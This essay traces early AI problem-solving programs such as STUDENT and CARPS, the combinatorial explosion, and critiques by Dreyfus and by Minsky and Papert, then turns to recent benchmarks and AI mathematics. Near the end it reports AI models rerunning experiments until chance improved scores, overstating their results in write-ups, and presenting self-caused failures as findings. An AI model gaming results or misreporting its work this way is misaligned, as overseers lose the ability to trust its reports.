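STUDENT accepted only seven forms of question and had no general way to handle dependent clauses, so users had to choose their sentences carefully. Each simple sentence had to produce one complete equation, except in pairs such as "A number is added to 18. This sum is 67", where the second sentence completes an expression from the first. STUDENT had nowhere to store a statement such as "a ship is traveling east", which is useful information but not an equation.

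STUDENT could solve only linear equations. The square in Tom's problem caused no difficulty because the number being squared was known. But suppose a rectangle has an area of 40 and is 3 units longer than it is wide. Its width w satisfies the quadratic equation w² + 3w = 40. The quadratic formula gives w = 5, but STUDENT had no method for solving quadratic equations.

STUDENT lacked the methods and knowledge to solve this problem or to connect the successful candidates with the admissions test, and more search would not have helped. Charniak observed that STUDENT needed no heuristics once it had its equations, because every problem then had the same form. There was little room to add more methods or knowledge, because the program already filled its computer's memory of about 32,000 words (fixed-size units of storage).

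Bobrow was optimistic about algebra, where he had found a part of English small enough to program and still useful. He was more cautious about English in general. He described STUDENT as "a first step toward natural language communication with computers" and expected further work on his theory of how sentences convey meaning to produce much more sophisticated systems. The theory went beyond what STUDENT could do, because it allowed a sentence's meaning to depend on the sentences around it and on knowledge that the speaker and listener share.

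### CARPS: word problems in calculus

Charniak's program, CARPS (Calculus Rate Problem Solver), shows how far the approach could go with more memory and a better way of storing information. Charniak wrote it for his master's degree under Joel Moses, who wrote SIN, and used Moses's routines for differentiating and simplifying expressions. His computer had about a quarter of a million words of memory, of which CARPS used 45,000.

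The main addition was what Charniak called a structure, a tree that holds all the program's information about one object, such as its shape, contents, position and speed. Several sentences can add to the same structure, so a sentence no longer has to supply a whole equation. Structures also helped CARPS recognise when different descriptions referred to the same thing. "Conical pile" adds a shape to the structure for the pile, and "pile of sand" adds its contents, whereas STUDENT would have treated the two phrases as unrelated.

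CARPS could also use some knowledge about objects to interpret a sentence. In a problem about water flowing into a conical filter, it took "the altitude" to mean the filter's altitude because it had stored the fact that cones have altitudes.

One of the problems CARPS solved is about a 20-foot ladder that leans against a house. The foot of the ladder is 12 feet from the house and is moving away from the house at 2 feet per second, and the program has to find how fast the top is moving. The word "ladder" leads CARPS to a stored equation based on Pythagoras' theorem:

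length² = height² + distance from the house²

The height is therefore √(20² − 12²) = 16 feet. Differentiating the equation with respect to time gives a velocity of −(12 × 2)/16 = −1.5 feet per second, where the minus sign means the top is moving down.

Charniak then removed the words "from the house", leaving the ladder's foot just "moving away". To his surprise, the program failed, because it required a direction for every velocity and the text no longer gave one. People assume the foot is sliding directly away from the house because they know about ladders and gravity.

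CARPS had solved 14 problems by the time Charniak wrote his thesis, most of them from textbooks and some with small changes to the wording. All were about distances or volumes. The program chose between these two types by counting key words, and got its equations from a list Charniak had prepared for words such as "ladder", "shadow" and "conical". It could not work out in an unfamiliar situation that, say, two triangles were similar. Charniak thought a better program would need a separate geometry solver to find such relationships.

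*Computer Understanding of Physics Problems Stated in Natural Language* (1976) reported that ISAAC, a similar program for physics, solved twenty problems about levers and other rigid bodies at rest. Most of the problems came unedited from school and college textbooks. ISAAC was an advance in handling ordinary textbook English, but it too was limited to one type of problem.

Charniak found that understanding even a word as simple as "from" could require knowledge of the world. In one problem, a cable pulls in a barge whose deck is 10 feet below a dock. People take "24 ft from" the dock to mean the horizontal distance across the water. In another, a boy flies a kite at a height of 150 feet, and it moves horizontally away from him. When the kite is "250 ft from him", people take this as the length of the string.

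The answer depends on which distance is 250 feet. If it is the length of the string, the kite is 200 feet away horizontally, and the boy must let out string at 16 feet per second. If it is the horizontal distance, he must let out string at about 17 feet per second. Charniak explained the different readings by noting that docks extend down to the level of the boat, while kites don't extend down to the ground. He concluded that calculus word problems require a lot of this kind of knowledge, and he had no plan for building it into a program.

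## Did the combinatorial explosion stop these programs, and does it stop AI today?

None of the three programs tried every possible sequence of steps. SAINT generated about five subgoals per problem, ANALOGY paired only similar shapes, and STUDENT needed no heuristics once it had its equations. Most of their known failures came from something the programmer had not supplied, such as a substitution for square roots in SAINT or a method for quadratic equations in STUDENT.

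The combinatorial explosion therefore explains why more searching could not make up for the missing knowledge, although it isn't how these programs failed. Take ∫ x√(x + 1) dx, which SAINT could have solved with the substitution y = √(x + 1). Suppose Slagle had told it to try every string of four symbols from a set of ten. The expression √(x + 1) needs four (√, +, x and 1), so it would be among the 10⁴ = 10,000 candidates. SAINT spent roughly 25 seconds on each subgoal, so testing them all would have taken about three days. A problem that needed two such substitutions in a row would have had 100 million candidates and taken almost eighty years. Many of the strings would be meaningless, but the number left to test would still grow exponentially. A single hand-coded rule about square roots makes this search unnecessary.

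Later programs also suggest that knowledge was the more immediate limit. SIN had more methods than SAINT and solved more problems with less search. Memory constrained SAINT and STUDENT, but CARPS had plenty of spare memory and still depended on the equations Charniak had given it.

### Dreyfus: a first success may not be a first step

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, thought the problem was more basic than missing facts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he argued that early success need not be a step towards general intelligence, just as climbing a tree is not progress towards the moon. He said programs had to check possibilities one by one, while people could often pick out what mattered without considering the rest. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he added that human understanding depends on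 a background of practical know-how that nobody could fully write down as facts and rules.

The first point is sound. Bobrow called STUDENT a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language, but its success with algebra problems could not show that its method would lead there. Charniak's trouble with the word "from" supports the second point, since each new situation seemed to need another piece of everyday knowledge.

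Neither point rules out a machine acquiring the background some other way. Dreyfus's argument is strongest against hand-coded knowledge and weaker against systems that learn from data, because nobody has to write the background down for them. In a narrow subject, a first success could also be a real first step, as the progress from SAINT to SIN and Risch's algorithm shows.

### Minsky and Papert: power or knowledge

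Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that even a young child was far more versatile than their laboratory's "toy" programs. Each program could do only one kind of thing, and changing what it did usually required a major redesign. But they disagreed with Dreyfus about the remedy.

They described two strategies for improving a program. The "power" strategy looks for better general methods for any subject, such as faster ways to search a tree. The "knowledge" strategy looks for better ways to express and use particular facts, models and plans. They admitted that the contrast was a caricature, but they favoured knowledge. Their main evidence was the record of general-purpose theorem provers, which did well with simple problems and a restricted set of facts. When researchers relaxed the restrictions, the programs ground to "an exponential stop of one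 sort or another".

The theorem provers are a much better example of Bostrom's explanation than SAINT, ANALOGY or STUDENT. They could fail on advanced theorems when they had too little knowledge, and on easy questions when they had too much, because the extra facts gave them more to combine and they had no way to pick out the relevant ones. Adding knowledge can therefore cause an explosion unless the program also has a way to decide when to use it. SIN had such guidance for integration, because it used clues to choose which method to try.

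Minsky and Papert defended microworlds by comparing them to physicists' simplified models. A physicist might begin by assuming that a system has perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then give the absurd result of infinite resistance at one frequency. An experienced physicist recognises this as a sign of resonance and switches to a model that includes damping. Almost every statement in the first model is literally false, but the model helps the physicist see what to examine next. Minsky and Papert planned to build many microworlds and learn how to join them.

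This answers the complaint that microworlds are unrealistic, but joining them together was the hard part. A physicist knows which model to try next and when to distrust it, and Minsky and Papert had no general method for giving a program that judgement. They warned that each new problem area "fills a new catalogue" of common-sense knowledge, and that they should not expect easy progress until a system knew as much as a child leaving elementary school.

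Minsky and Papert also doubted the approach that eventually supplied much of this knowledge. Some researchers hoped to train networks with several layers by making many small numerical adjustments. Minsky and Papert suspected that no algorithm of this kind could work, though they said they could not prove it. They were largely right about what the early programs lacked, but wrong about this method. Today's leading AI systems are many-layered networks that developers train in this way.

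### What does an intelligence-test score show about a machine?

According to Minsky and Papert, ANALOGY did about as well on standard geometric analogy tests as a fifteen-year-old. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but Evans had built ANALOGY for only one kind of question, so its score was not evidence of other abilities, as a person's would be. It could not have attempted a vocabulary test, for example.

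François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to make this sort of preparation harder. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The task resembles ANALOGY's, except that the rule is different in every puzzle and the solver must produce the answer instead of choosing from five. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

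A modern relative of ANALOGY does much worse. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that combines hand-written pattern matchers with a search for short rules. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. The competition uses a different, private set, so its scores are only roughly comparable with AlexNot's.

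ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

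OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, but scored poorly on these puzzle games. This gap is even stranger, and it would be very surprising in a person. The model's score tripled once the software let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories, so a machine's score depends partly on the software around the model. A high score on one test is also still a less reliable guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's.

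### One system for all three tasks

Researchers have also replaced hand-written integration rules with learning. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a neural network on functions paired with their integrals. They produced many of the pairs by differentiating random functions, which is easy, and using each original function as the integral of its derivative. The network beat Mathematica on their test problems, although these came from the same kind of random process as the training examples.

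That network was still specialized. The evidence about how well today's general models integrate is more indirect, because researchers now test them on much harder mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which belongs to a field that uses integrals throughout.

Learned systems had more trouble with word problems than their early scores suggested. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and models' scores fell. Scores fell further when the researchers added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered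 185. STUDENT could not have made that mistake, because it had no way to turn the remark about size into an equation.

Those models are now two years old. A model may do well on such tests because it has memorised similar problems. Unsolved research problems guard against this better than reworded textbook exercises do, since there should be no solution to memorise. But a problem thought to be unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that turned out to be in the literature already. Memorisation cannot explain how AI has since solved many long-studied problems.

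The most important change since 1964 is that a single general-purpose model can now work on integrals, visual puzzles and word problems. Slagle, Evans and Bobrow each wrote a program for just one of these.

### How learning narrows a search

A learned model still has an enormous number of possible next steps, but training makes it much more likely to produce steps that resemble ones that worked before. This is a heuristic in the same sense as SAINT's, except that the model learns it from data and can apply it to many subjects.

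Suppose a proof needs d steps, and the model chooses a right step with probability p each time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability p^d, so the model needs about 1/p^d attempts on average. The table assumes that the steps are independent and that every failure means starting again.

| Chance of a right step | Attempts for 50 steps | Attempts for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
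| 90% | about 190 | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The growth is still exponential, with 1/p in place of the branching factor b. But a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an effective branching factor of about 1.01, so a hundred steps are manageable.

Checking each step helps even more. If the model could tell at once that a step was wrong, it could retry that step alone. Even with a 50% chance of getting each step right, it would then need about 100 tries at single steps to finish a fifty-step proof, instead of 1.1 × 10^15 tries at the whole proof.

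Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, provides part of this help. If a model proposes a step that breaks the rules of logic, Lean rejects it immediately. But Lean also accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof, so the model still has to be good at choosing steps that do.

### Extension to harder problems

The early programs' methods often failed on harder problems of the same kind. The best evidence that current AI does much better is Damon Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Binder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts, then counted how many had been solved since May 2026 by AI alone or by people with heavy AI assistance.

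| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The ranking measures attention rather than difficulty, but mathematicians had attempted many of these problems for decades. AI's success rate did not drop sharply among the most famous problems, as it probably would have if AI could solve only the easy ones.

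Earlier in the year, AI's mathematical successes seemed narrower. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) said that the greatest of them had come from Erdős's problems, and asked what made these problems unusual. Binder's larger count doesn't support other observers' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 highest-ranked problems, about one AI solution in five was an explicit counterexample, while people's solutions from the past decade included about one in four.

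The October results also came from across mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". MACSYMA's users had to decide which of its procedures might help with a new problem, but here the model made the connection.

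Learned guidance has greatly raised the level of difficulty at which the combinatorial explosion makes problems impractical to solve, but the explosion has not gone away. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372, so more than nine in ten produced no reported result. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Binder estimates that a solution cost about $110 on average, based on nine problems with usable data, but that a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow cost $2.7 million. These estimates are very uncertain, but a difference of more than 20,000 times suggests that some problems still require vastly more work than others.

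### Work without a clear test

Much paid work lacks the precise question and definite standard of success that a mathematical problem usually has. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents, models that can use software and carry out long tasks, real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

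When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 16.1%, according to figures reproduced by Human Progress, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a large improvement in thirteen months, but the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects.

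AI research itself is a harder test, because the agent must decide what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised processors to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how successful and original their methods were.

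Kirgis and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) lists poor judgement of what is worth publishing and ineffective backtracking among the causes. SAINT could always go back to its waiting list, but an open-ended research project has no complete list of alternatives, and no measure as simple as SAINT's measure of depth for deciding when to abandon one.

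### Does the old pattern persist?

There is a good case that the combinatorial explosion still stops AI. AI's most impressive results are in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train models on huge numbers of tasks. Mathematics might then be a very large microworld, and success there could be as poor a guide to open-ended work as SAINT's examination results were to geometry. Each new field would need its own training data and automatic grading, as it once needed hand-coded knowledge.

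Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work fit this account. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The newer models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also fell short of the employee standard.

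The best reply is that general models have improved in many fields without a separate redesign for each. Binder describes their mathematical ability as largely a side effect of work on models for coding and other commercially valuable tasks. SAINT's success at integration had no comparable side effects. The Remote Labor Index also covers many kinds of work and relies on human judges, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is hard to explain as progress within one microworld. Models can also do more and more tasks that they once couldn't. For example, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

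The reply is convincing on breadth, since current models routinely move from one subject to another, which the early programs could not do at all. The case for a persistent limit is stronger for judgement, such as choosing a promising research question or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, but even that evidence may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

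Epoch AI has already met one such difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher than Sol on the invention task, but it probably adapted the human method from its training data. A fair repeat needs a discovery too recent to be in that data, and Epoch AI plans to run the test again.
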